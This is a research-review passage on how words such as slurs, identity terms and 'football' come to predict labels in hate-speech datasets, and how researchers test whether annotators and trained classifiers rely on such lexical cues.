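Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, looked for differences in meaning rather than in single words. They used 44,813 annotation records for comments about people of color, and represented each comment by the average position of its words in a space where related words lie close together. They then tested whether different directions in that space predict a high hate score for white annotators and annotators of color.

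The difference was statistically significant but small, explaining about 1.9% of the variation remaining after accounting for what the groups shared. Words about attacks, disease and racism predicted high scores more strongly for white annotators, while Spanish-language material and emotional commentary about race predicted them more strongly for annotators of color. These themes are tentative because the neighbouring words changed considerably when the researchers used a different set of word positions.

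A more basic problem with the study is that its hate score combines the answers of everyone who labelled a comment, as one of the corpus's builders explains in Hugging Face's *hatespeech 3-class column* thread. If a white annotator and a Black annotator disagree completely about a comment, their records still carry the same score.

The analysis therefore cannot show that two groups judged the same comment differently. Each annotator's answers feed into the combined score, so a real difference in judgement could appear in weakened form, but the groups could also appear to differ because they received different comments. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki also treated the records as independent, although several can share one comment and score, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Repeating the analysis with each annotator's own answers would fix the main problem.

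### Individuals matter more than groups

Annotators within a demographic group may differ more than the groups differ from each other. In the data that Hoeken and colleagues analysed, 48 annotators produced about 12,000 labels, three for each word in context. The researchers tested which factors predicted an annotator's disagreement with the majority, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Disagreement had a V of 0.14 with the individual annotator and 0.07 with ethnicity, and gender had no significant effect.

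The highest Cramér's V, 0.29, was for the combination of the annotator and the aspect of a person that the word described, such as appearance or profession. Cramér's V rises when the data are split into many small groups, and with 48 annotators and around ten aspects, chance alone would give a value of about 0.2. The result suggests that annotators are sensitive to different kinds of words, but the effect is much weaker than 0.29 would imply.

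Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found a similar pattern in English and Spanish tweets that people labelled for sexism. Going by the variances they report, the tweet itself accounted for about 79% of the variation in labels and the individual annotator for about 13%. They attribute around 8% to demographics, but random variation alone contributes roughly that much in their type of model.

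### Labels from language models

Dataset builders increasingly use large language models as annotators, and these models may rely on trigger words more or less than people do. Mohammadi and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They trained BERT on the human sexism labels and used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to its predictions. "Sl\*t", "women", "girls" and "wife" were among the most important English words. BERT learned these cues from people's labels, so a large language model labelling the tweets itself might rely on different words.

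The researchers then put the important words in bold and asked several language models from 2024 to label the tweets. The bold type might bring a model's labels closer to people's if the model had been giving these words less weight than people did. On English tweets, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, rose from 50% to 59%. The accuracy of OpenAI's larger GPT-4o fell from 76% to 73%, but the test had only 326 tweets, so the drop amounts to about ten tweets and could easily be chance.

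*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) notes that some programs that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful can respond more to specific trigger words than to the reply's overall meaning, but describes the effect as limited so far. This is weak evidence about abuse datasets because chatbot replies differ from social media posts.

A direct test would be to have people and a current language model label the same posts under the same instructions, then compare each word's odds ratio in the two sets of labels. A higher odds ratio for "n\*gga" in the model's labels would mean that the word is more strongly associated with the model's labels than with people's. It would not show whose labels were better, because people may also give the word too much or too little weight.

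### Separating labelling from collection

Labelling the same posts twice is the simplest way to isolate the effect of labelling, since the collection stays fixed. For AbuseEval, experts took the 4,640 of OLID's 14,100 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled offensive and decided which were abusive in the narrower, intentional sense. By Yin and Zubiaga's counts, the odds that crowdworkers labelled a tweet offensive were 7 times as high if it contained a listed slur or swear word, but the odds that experts labelled it abusive were only 2.7 times as high. Among the offensive tweets, the experts found 52% of those with a listed word abusive, compared with 68% of those without one.

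The same words in the same tweets can therefore be a strong cue for one label and a much weaker cue for another. But AbuseEval changed both the annotators and the question, so it does not show which change caused the difference.

A better experiment would assign annotators to groups at random and change one thing at a time. An extension of Sap and colleagues' work could show one group a tweet's likely dialect without advice about words, and another group the advice without the dialect. Other groups could see the tweet with its surrounding conversation, or with the suspected word removed, as when Samory and colleagues removed "call me sexist, but".

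Suppose 10% of the posts in a dataset are labelled hateful. Annotators who see only the text label 50% of the posts containing a certain word hateful, while a second group, which also sees the conversations, labels 20% of the same posts hateful. Missing context then explains the difference between 50% and 20%, but the word still predicts the label because 20% is twice the base rate.

To test whether the way posts were collected explains the remaining association, the builder can take a random sample from the platform and have annotators label it with the same context. If posts with the word are no more likely to be hateful in this sample than other posts, the remaining association came from the collection. The sample must be very large, because at the base rate Tonneau and colleagues found, 1,000 posts containing an unrelated word would include only about three hateful ones.

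## Deciding whether a word signals harm or an artefact

Relabelling posts and drawing new random samples can reveal why a word is associated with a label, but both are slow, and a ranked list may contain hundreds of words. Sorting the list by hand is quicker. Ramponi and Tonelli did this for the 200 tokens with the highest average scores on Reddit, Twitter, Gab and Stormfront.

### Sorting 200 tokens by hand

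Two annotators decided whether each token was potentially hateful and whether it related to a minority identity, which sorted the tokens into four kinds. Ramponi and Tonelli called the potentially hateful tokens "authentic" and the others "spurious".

| | Related to an identity | Not related to an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | "n\*gro", "f\*ggot", "b\*tch", "n\*gga" | "hate", "stupid", "kill", "racist" |
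| Spurious | "jews", "women", "muslim", "gay" | "people", "country", "illegal", "kids" |

They use "lexical artifact" for any token that strongly predicts the label, including slurs, so their term means the same as "lexical cue" and is broader than "artefact".

Both annotators had a background in linguistics and language technology and had worked on hate speech with non-governmental organisations. They saw five randomly chosen posts containing each token. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.69. They then discussed their disagreements and corrected some answers, which raised kappa to 0.83. The 0.69 better indicates how well two people would agree if they worked separately.

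The annotators eventually agreed that 122 of the 200 tokens were spurious, of which 40 were related to an identity and 82 were not. Word fragments such as "##ing" make up 33 of the 82. Some of the other decisions are hard to defend. "Kill" and "rape" count as authentic, but "murdered", "genocide" and "burn" count as spurious. "Racist" is authentic and "racism" is spurious. A high kappa shows only that the annotators agreed, so their decisions could still be wrong.

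A bigger limitation is that the annotators judged what a token means, not why it predicts the label, so their spurious and authentic lists may not separate artefacts from real associations with hate. "Jews" is on the spurious list because the word itself is neutral. But the Stormfront posts are a random sample from a white supremacist forum, and "jews" probably predicts hate there because the forum's users attack Jews. "N\*gga" is on the authentic list, although Sap and colleagues' experiment suggests that part of its association with hate comes from labelling by annotators who don't know how Black Americans use it.

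### What the cross-platform score measures

Comparing platforms gives some evidence about where an association comes from. Ramponi and Tonelli's paper describes the comparison with this formula, where D is the set of platforms and PMI₀₋₁ is a token's score on one platform, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

S = (1/|D|) × Σ log₂(PMI₀₋₁)

The reported scores cannot have been computed this way. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is never positive, so no token could have a positive average, but the paper reports scores of at least 0.33 for all of the top 200 tokens.

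The released code, which Variationist includes, applies the steps in a different order from the paper's formula. It takes the logarithm of each token's weighted PMI, sets negative results to zero, and then rescales the scores. For the invented words A, B and C, whose weighted PMI scores were 16.6, 464 and 175, this gives 0.46, 1 and 0.84 if B has the highest score in the dataset. The formula's order would give −4.8, 0 and −1.4. The paper's example scores for Reddit run from 1.00 down to 0.74 for the top ten tokens, which fits the code and not the formula. The code scores one dataset at a time, so the cross-platform score is presumably the plain average of the per-dataset scores.

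On any one platform, 0.33 is a low threshold. If the top token has a weighted PMI of 1,000, another token needs only 10 to reach the threshold. But the threshold is too high for a token that predicts hate on just one of the four platforms. Even if it has the top score there, its average is only 0.25 if it scores zero on the other three.

This probably happened to "RT" and "Trump". Both were in the top ten on Twitter, and Ramponi and Tonelli use them as examples of spurious tokens, but neither is among the 122 tokens on their final list. "Football" would probably have dropped out in the same way if the Waseem and Hovy tweets had been one of the four datasets.

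Averaging scores across datasets makes artefacts of collection harder to find, because it hides words that predict the label in only one dataset. Listing the words whose score on one platform is far above their average would be more useful. A large gap helps the researcher choose which searches and communities to look into, but it doesn't prove that a word is an artefact. For example, "ez" is a real taunt in Dota 2 and might mean nothing elsewhere.

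### Why "jews" and "women" stay near the top

Even a word that predicts hate on every platform may not be a sign of harm. The identity terms "Jews" and "women" ranked fourth and seventh by average score, and identity terms also recurred across the nine datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined.

People attack the same groups in many places, so a word that names a group can have a real association with the hateful label without being hostile. The definition of the label also contributes to this association. Ramponi and Tonelli counted a post as hateful only if it attacked a protected group or someone for belonging to one, and they labelled insults aimed at individuals for other reasons as non-hateful. Hateful posts therefore usually have to refer to a group in some way, which other posts need not do.

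Averaging also doesn't remove labelling habits that the datasets share. If annotators of all four datasets too often labelled text containing "n\*gga" as abusive, the word's average score would stay high. Comparing platforms can show that an association is specific to one platform, but not whether a word expresses hate, names a common target, or is misread by annotators everywhere.

### Publishing the word list with the dataset

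Some dataset builders publish a "data statement", which describes who made a dataset, how they made it and what biases it may have. Ramponi and Tonelli propose adding an "artifacts statement" with three parts:

1. At least ten of the tokens that best predict each label of interest, preferably with their scores.
2. The definition of each of those labels.
3. The method used to compute the scores, including any clean-up of the text and removal of duplicates.

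Ramponi and Tonelli's code can produce the list in a form ready for a paper. In their example for the Reddit dataset, "gay" scores 0.79 and "women" 0.76. The third part matters more than it may seem to, because the list could look quite different if duplicates were left in. They removed 10,911 duplicates from the Founta tweets, some of which appeared more than 100 times.

The template could also ask how many posts contain each word and what share of them are hateful. Readers cannot work out either number from a score such as 0.79 for "gay", and both would be easier to interpret than the score. The search terms and any instructions to annotators about particular words would help readers work out where an association came from.

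*CKBP v2* (2023) reports a similar check on its dataset of commonsense statements labelled plausible or implausible. It used the z-statistic, ignored words that appeared fewer than 20 times, and found that 83 of 3,852 words were significantly associated with a label. It concluded that these words were too infrequent to affect the dataset's quality much. Whether all 83 are artefacts depends on what makes a correlation spurious, and researchers disagree about that.

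### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two things. Machine learning researchers rarely use the term so strictly. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers and found that only 12 relied on causation to call a correlation spurious. They grouped the other reasons into four kinds, and many papers gave more than one.

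| A correlation is spurious if... | Papers |
|---|---|
| it does not hold on new data | 126 |
| it is irrelevant to the task | 104 |
| using it causes harm | 80 |
| a person would not use it | 53 |

"Football" is spurious for all four reasons. It has nothing to do with sexism, it fails on ordinary tweets about matches, no human moderator would rely on it, and a classifier that does will flag innocent football fans. Identity terms are harder to judge. Bell and Wang point out that online abuse does target minority groups, so the correlation between mentions of those groups and toxicity is true and stable. But a classifier that uses it will penalise innocent posts about them. The correlation is therefore acceptable by the first reason but spurious by the third.

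### The claim that every single-word correlation is spurious

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that when the task is to understand language, any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always change what the word contributes. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a reviewer can also negate the word or use it sarcastically, so a reader needs the rest of the sentence to judge. By this standard, every word in a good dataset appears equally often with every label.

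They use a simple model to explain why real datasets fall short. Suppose someone builds a dataset from a pool of posts in which a certain word is equally common in hateful and harmless posts. Each time the word turns up in a harmless post, the builder rejects that post with probability r and draws another. Of every 100 posts drawn that contain the word, 50 are hateful and all of them go in. The other 50 are harmless, and 50 × (1 − r) of them go in. The share of the word's posts that are hateful is then

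p = 50 / (50 + 50 × (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If the builder rejects half of the harmless posts that contain the word (r = 0.5), the dataset gets 50 hateful posts with the word for every 25 harmless ones, so p, the share of posts with the word that are hateful, is 0.67. If the builder rejects none of the harmless posts, p is 0.5, and if the builder rejects all of them, p is 1.

Collecting more posts in the same way does not remove the bias, because p approaches 1/(2 − r) rather than 0.5. If r is only 0.1, p is about 0.53. The expected z-statistic is then 0.5 in a dataset with 100 posts containing the word, which looks like chance, and 5.3 in a dataset with 10,000. The bias is the same size in both, but a test will detect it in the larger dataset, and a classifier has more opportunity to learn it there. Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out, not if they share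 a prejudice or all follow the same misleading instructions.

A search for abuse can have much the same effect, though Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people literally build datasets this way. In a made-up example, 10 of every 100 posts about football are hateful, a rate that is far too high but makes the counting easy. If a search for sexist remarks finds all 10 but misses 75 of the 90 harmless posts, 40% of the football posts in the dataset will be hateful. Here r is 75/90, or 0.83.

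The model explains "football" better than it explains slurs, which would be more common in hateful posts even in a random sample with no posts rejected. Gardner and colleagues would still call a slur's correlation with the label spurious, because they want to test whether a machine understands language. They concede that a word like "amazing" is useful if the aim is to classify reviews accurately. Their definition therefore suits tests of language understanding, but it is a poor guide to which words a content moderation system should ignore.

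Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument also applies to combinations of words. Their example is a dataset of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a classifier could memorise the four phrases, and would then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good".

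If the correlation between a single word and a label is spurious because context can override it, then so is the correlation for a pair of words, and so on up to whole posts. A dataset with no such correlations would give a model nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that readers need default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because writers leave much unsaid. Similarly, a moderator who sees "idiot" in a short post without context will reasonably assume it is an insult.

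### What happens when the word changes

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) replied to Gardner and colleagues by separating two questions that their definition conflates: whether a word predicts the label, and whether changing the word would change the label. Eisenstein used made-up restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious" to show that either can be true without the other.

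Suppose 80% of reviews about pizza are positive and 80% of reviews about sushi are negative. "Pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change its sentiment. The correlation between "football" and sexism is of the same kind.

Suppose that half of the reviews are positive, and that positive and negative reviews both use "wasn't" instead of "was" half the time. Positive reviews are then split evenly between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" appears equally often in both, so its PMI with either label is zero. Yet swapping it for "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of every review that contains it.

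Something similar could happen with a slur. Suppose 10% of the posts in a dataset are hateful, and 100 posts contain a certain slur, of which 10 use it as an attack and 90 quote it to object to it. The slur's PMI with "hateful" is zero, so it would not appear on a list of lexical cues. But in the 10 attacks, the slur may be all that makes the post hateful.

Such an exact balance is very rare, so almost every word will correlate with the label to some degree. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the correlations that matter, and that doing so takes knowledge of the language and the task. For example, the sentiment of a film review shouldn't depend on which actors were in the film. Correlations like the one with "pizza" are riskier because what people write about changes more easily between settings than what words mean. Another group of reviewers may dislike pizza, but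 is very unlikely to use "delicious" as a complaint.

Eisenstein's test works well for artefacts of collection, but for artefacts of labelling the answer depends on whose label counts. Annotators might call a friendly tweet hateful because it contains "n\*gga", but call it harmless if "friend" replaced that word. The word then influenced their label, so by this test the correlation is not spurious. The test detects the mistake only if the labels come from people who know how the author's community uses the word.

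### Irrelevant words and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turned the idea of changing a word into two probabilities. Applied to a word w and the label "hateful", they are:

- Probability of necessity (PN): among hateful posts that contain w, the chance that replacing w with another word that fits would make the post no longer hateful.
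- Probability of sufficiency (PS): among non-hateful posts without w, the chance that putting w in would make the post hateful.

Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that this makes practically every word spurious to some degree, since context can nearly always change the outcome. It is more useful to distinguish spurious words with a low PN from those with a high PN.

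A director's name in a film review has a low PN and a low PS, because neither replacing it nor adding it affects whether the review is positive. The name is irrelevant, so a classifier should ignore it. A classifier should use the word "not", though never on its own, because nobody can tell whether "the difference will not grow" contradicts another sentence without reading the "not". This is true even though negation words looked like an artefact in Gururangan and colleagues' sentence pairs, where they predicted that the second sentence was false.

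Sometimes common sense is enough to judge the two probabilities. Otherwise, a researcher can use a language model to suggest replacements for the word, then ask people to label the altered posts.

Joshi and colleagues found that the distinction also matters when trying to fix a classifier. To create an irrelevant cue, they added "!!" to a quarter of the sentence pairs in a dataset, so that 90% of the pairs with "!!" had the same label. Removing information about a cue from a model's internal representation of the text was effective for irrelevant cues like this one, but it considerably worsened the model's predictions when the cue was necessary, as negation is.

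It is also harder to measure whether a model relies too much on a necessary word. Replacing an irrelevant word should not change the prediction, so any change is an error. With a necessary word, the prediction often should change, so the researcher has to keep the word and change its context instead. The result then depends on which contexts they choose.

Joshi and colleagues had this problem with another cue, the overlap in words between two sentences. When the sentences shared most of their words but the second did not follow from the first, the language model RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time on one test set and 56.2% on another. The second test set used constructions, such as the passive voice, that were rare in the training data, so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on the overlap.

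### Four words, four definitions

The table applies these definitions to four words, with "hateful" as the label. The first column of verdicts comes directly from a paper, and the others are judgements about how each definition would apply.

| Word | Ramponi and Tonelli | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein: if the word changes, the label... | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "r\*tarded" | Authentic | Spurious | usually changes | Necessary, sometimes sufficient |
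| "Muslim" | Spurious | Spurious | changes in some posts | Often necessary, rarely sufficient |
| "football" | Spurious | Spurious | stays the same | Irrelevant |
| "RT" | Spurious | Spurious | nearly always stays the same | Nearly always irrelevant |

"Football" is an artefact under all four definitions. Replacing it with "tennis" in "Women should never be allowed to announce football" leaves the post just as sexist. "RT" is almost as clearly an artefact, except when someone retweets a post to object to it. Deleting "RT" could then make another person's words look like the user's own.

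A classifier's use of "r\*tarded" is a fault only under Gardner and colleagues' definition. Replacing the word with a neutral one usually removes the attack, but adding it to a harmless post doesn't always create one. Someone who calls a late train "r\*tarded" is being offensive but may not be attacking anyone.

The verdicts on "Muslim" differ most. The invented post "Muslims should all be deported" is still hateful if "Jews" replaces "Muslims". If "landlords" replaces it, the post is still hostile, but most definitions would no longer count it as hate speech because landlords are not a protected group. The PN of "Muslim" therefore depends on how many replacements name another protected group. If people relabelled 100 altered posts and found 40 no longer hateful, the PN would be 0.4. The PS is close to zero because adding "Muslim" to a post about a new bakery does not make it hateful.

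Ramponi and Tonelli's label implies that a classifier would do better without the word, and they tested this by removing or masking such terms. Joshi and colleagues' analysis suggests that the classifier should use the fact that a post is about Muslims to help separate hate speech from other insults, but flag the post only if it also contains an attack, which is harder to achieve.

A classifier that could tell harm from an artefact would treat the same attack alike whichever protected group it named. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) compares how large language models judge sentences that differ only in the identity term, and the reasons they give when their judgements differ. Performance still varied by group, and current models showed the same pattern of errors as classifiers trained in 2021.

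### Using a word because it works

Such words can still be useful because a detector has to find abuse on a particular platform. If a word predicts abuse there, a detector that ignores it will miss abuse or flag more harmless posts. A detector for Dota 2 chat should therefore use "ez".

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) supports part of this argument. It distinguishes stable cues, which predict the label in every setting, from unstable ones, whose correlation with the label varies between settings. Unstable cues often contain information that the stable ones lack, so ignoring them can make a classifier less accurate. Its method applies a classifier based on stable cues to unlabelled data from the new setting, then uses the predictions to learn how the unstable cues relate to the label there. For example, a detector could use well-known insults to find likely abuse on a new gaming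 platform, then learn which local taunts appear alongside them.

The proof that this works assumes that stable and unstable cues occur independently of each other among posts with the same label. That is doubtful for identity terms. Even among hateful posts, slurs against Muslims probably appear with the word "Muslim" more often than other slurs do.

Usefulness does not justify relying on "football", because a word's correlation with abuse has to hold on the platform and not just in the dataset. Wiegand and colleagues found that ordinary tweets about football are rarely abusive, yet their classifier flagged most of them. Anyone who wants to use a word for practical reasons should therefore first measure how well it predicts abuse in a random sample of the posts the detector will see.

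"Muslim" might well pass that check, so the case against using it as a signal of harm has to rest on whom the errors harm. Suppose that 0.29% of all posts on a platform are hateful, as Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter, and that posts mentioning Muslims are 20 times as likely to be hateful as the average post. The PMI would be 4.3 bits, but only 5.8% of those posts would be hateful, so flagging all of them would be wrong about 94% of the time.

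A good classifier would combine the word with other evidence, but this would only make the problem less obvious. If an ambiguous phrase such as "they should all go home" appeared in 10% of hateful posts and 1% of harmless ones, whatever their topic, then among 10,000 posts mentioning Muslims it would appear in 58 hateful posts and about 94 harmless ones. So 38% of the posts that mention Muslims and contain the phrase would be hateful, compared with under 3% of all posts that contain it.

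A classifier that flags anything with at least a 30% chance of being hateful would therefore flag a post containing the phrase if it mentions Muslims, and usually not flag it otherwise. Its probabilities would be correct, and the 58 hateful posts would be worth finding. But the 94 harmless posts it flagged would all be about Muslims, and some would be by Muslims talking about their own lives. Bell and Wang cite a study by Dias Oliva and colleagues that found this kind of harm in practice. Toxicity detectors often rated neutral uses of "gay" and "lesbian" as highly toxic.

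Whether 58 correct flags justify 94 wrong ones depends on what happens to flagged posts. If the platform deletes them automatically, people who did nothing wrong lose their posts, and a detector that gives "Muslim" no weight on its own may be better even if it finds less hate. If a human moderator reviews them first, the wrong flags mainly take up the moderator's time. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that a model should sometimes decline to answer when the context is insufficient. A post that scores as hateful mainly because of the group it mentions is a good candidate for this treatment.

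## Testing whether a trained classifier relies on a word

A classifier may not use a word that predicts the label in its training data, since other words in the same posts may predict the label just as well. Two classifiers trained on the same data can also rely on different words.

Ravuru and Srivastava observed this with MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like those Gururangan and colleagues studied. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on it and tested ten patterns that predicted the labels. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. In one pattern, the first sentence contained a word such as "there" or "is" and the second contained "no" or "none". The odds of contradiction were 5.4 times as high for pairs with this pattern as for pairs without it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 7 percentage points but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa.

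### False alarms on harmless posts

The simplest test is to compare the classifier's false positive rates on posts with and without the word. Suppose a classifier flags 120 of 1,000 harmless posts that contain "Muslim" and 20 of 1,000 that don't. Its false positive rate is 12% with the word and 2% without it. The test doesn't require hateful posts, which can be hard to find in sufficient numbers. Wiegand and colleagues ran a version of this test by counting how many ordinary tweets about football their classifier flagged.

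A gap like this matters to the people whose posts the classifier flags, whatever the cause, but it does not show that the classifier is reacting to the word itself. Posts that mention Muslims may also mention war or terrorism more often than other posts, and the classifier may be reacting to those words.

The test also depends on correct labels. If annotators labelled friendly tweets containing "n\*gga" as hateful, a classifier that flags those tweets appears correct, and its false positive rate stays low.

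False positive rates can also miss smaller effects. Most classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A word that raises a harmless post's score from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the false positive rate, but it could push a borderline post over the threshold. Comparing average scores would reveal the increase.

### Swapping or deleting the word

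Changing one word in a post and leaving the rest alone gives more direct evidence. If the classifier gives "Anyone want to watch the football at mine tonight?" an abuse score of 0.8 and the same post with "tennis" a score of 0.1, the change of word must explain the difference. Averaging this difference over many posts shows how much the word usually matters.

Deleting a word is easier to automate than swapping it, but it can leave a broken sentence such as "Anyone want to watch the at mine tonight?" The score may then change because the classifier has rarely seen such sentences. Swapping avoids this problem, but it measures only the difference between the two words' effects on the score. Replacing "football" with "tennis" will barely change the score if the classifier also associates "tennis" with sexism, even though it relies on "football". Trying several replacements reduces this risk.

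An unchanged score doesn't prove that the classifier ignores the word. If a post contains two insults, removing one may leave the score near 1 because the other is enough. Swaps are therefore more informative on harmless posts, where little else raises the score.

The correct label also has to stay the same after the swap, and it may change when "landlords" replaces "Muslims" in a hateful post. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jewish" in a harmless post about a bakery should not change it. Swaps can also be used to test large language models, as in the 2026 comparison *Same Sentence, Different Construct*.

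### Hand-built test sets

Real posts rarely come in pairs that differ in just the right way, so researchers also write their own. Take three invented posts:

1. "I can't stand Muslims." (hateful)
2. "I'm proud to be Muslim." (harmless)
3. "Saying you can't stand Muslims is disgusting." (harmless)

A classifier that relies on the identity term will flag all three. One that relies on "can't stand" will get the second right but wrongly flag the third. The errors are therefore clues to what the classifier has learned.

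HateCheck (Röttger et al., 2021) is a prominent test set of this kind. Its posts include objections to hate speech, negated statements, reclaimed slurs and neutral mentions of groups. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), HateCheck showed that research models at the time were biased across target groups, including women, disabled people and immigrants. Perspective made fewer mistakes and showed no systematic bias against particular groups, but it still had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and objections to hate. HateCheck did not cover implicit hate or dialects.

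A hand-built set tests only for the shortcuts its writers thought of. A set about identity terms would never have exposed the problem with "football". The posts in hand-built sets are also usually shorter and clearer than real ones, so error rates on them are a poor guide to how often a classifier fails on a live platform.

### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues used several of these tests on moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, so the results are for older versions of the services. Outsiders can't inspect the models behind such services, but they can edit a post and see how its score changes.

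The table shows false positive rates on four datasets. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-generated statements, and SBIC contains mostly social media posts. Both include a lot of implicit hate. The abuse in CivilComments and HateXplain is more explicit.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | CivilComments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 12.9% | 7.5% | 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 76.8% |
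| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 32.0% | 20.4% | 61.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 9.0% | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 21.8% | 3.3% | 42.3% |

The results for some groups were far worse than these averages. In ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. It therefore flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones, or 92.5%. A classifier with a low false positive rate can still miss most hateful statements. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

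To isolate the effect of identity terms, Hartmann and colleagues made 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one. They swapped the terms in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 sentences from HateXplain. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores most consistently across all five services. The average difference was 0.24 for "gay" but 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service had the largest differences for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in hateful sentences. In most tests, terms for Latinx people scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

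The swap results did not always match the false positive rates. Google's service flagged harmless posts about Muslims so often that Hartmann and colleagues expected Muslim identity terms to raise its scores a lot, but the terms did not. The researchers suggest that the service may have reacted to related words such as "Islam" instead. A comparison of false positive rates alone can't rule out that possibility.

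Finally, they used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the services' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. SHAP blanks out different combinations of words and records how the score changes. Of the 50 words that contributed most to the Google service's false alarms on ToxiGen, 26 were identity terms. For OpenAI's service on the same dataset, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians".

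Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms along with the SHAP values. They attributed 27% of the Microsoft service's false alarms to identity terms in otherwise neutral posts, compared with 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. These are shares of each service's false alarms, so they do not measure how often a service makes this mistake.

Words can also make a classifier miss hate. "Lucky", "health" and "brave" were among the words that contributed most when services labelled hateful ToxiGen statements harmless. A list of words tied only to the hateful label would not include them.

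### How UNMASK works

All of these tests except SHAP need someone to choose the words first. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, published in August 2026, automates both the search for patterns and the test. On comments labelled for toxicity, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads batches of comments without their labels and proposes patterns. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that checks whether a comment has it. One such check looks for words like "idiot" and "stupid".
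2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, tests whether the code matches the description. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the program removes near-duplicates.
3. Fisher's exact test and a minimum odds ratio filter the patterns, which must then pass again on held-out comments. The program groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best from each group, and selects the ten with the highest scores for strength, frequency and precision.
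4. For each pattern, the program compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label with and without the pattern. For patterns associated with toxicity, this is the comparison of false positive rates described above.
5. GPT-4o edits comments to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Replacing a word with a close synonym does not count as removing it. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the label still fits. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
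6. The classifier scores each comment before and after the edit. The program counts a pattern as used if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, and 223 remained after the checks and deduplication. The statistical filters and scoring then reduced these to ten. Both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten. The table shows, for six of them, how many percentage points removing the pattern took off the probability of "toxic".

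| Pattern | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 | 51.0 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 | 40.1 |
| Interjections | 24.3 | 28.4 |

The largest effect is not necessarily the worst fault, because toxicity is a matter of degree but the label is only yes or no. Suppose GPT-4o changed "Only an idiot would vote for this mayor" to "Anyone who votes for this mayor has terrible judgement". Both might count as toxic, but the edited comment is milder, so a good classifier should give it a lower score. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their label, but that does not show whether they had become milder.

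### Patterns that BERT did not seem to use

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested BERT on two datasets of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The strongest patterns were lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns on one dataset and eight on the other appeared in enough reviews to be tested. BERT used none of the 13, and removing them changed its probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. These results come from one training run per dataset.

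Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because words like "excellent" express a reviewer's opinion and are not just a shortcut for predicting it. But the same explanation applies to "idiot" in toxic comments, and removing derogatory terms had the largest effect.

The instruction to preserve the label may explain the difference. When GPT-4o removes "excellent" from a positive review, it has to leave or add enough other praise to keep the review positive, and BERT can recognise that praise. If so, the result shows that BERT can classify the reviews without those words, but it may still use them when they are present.

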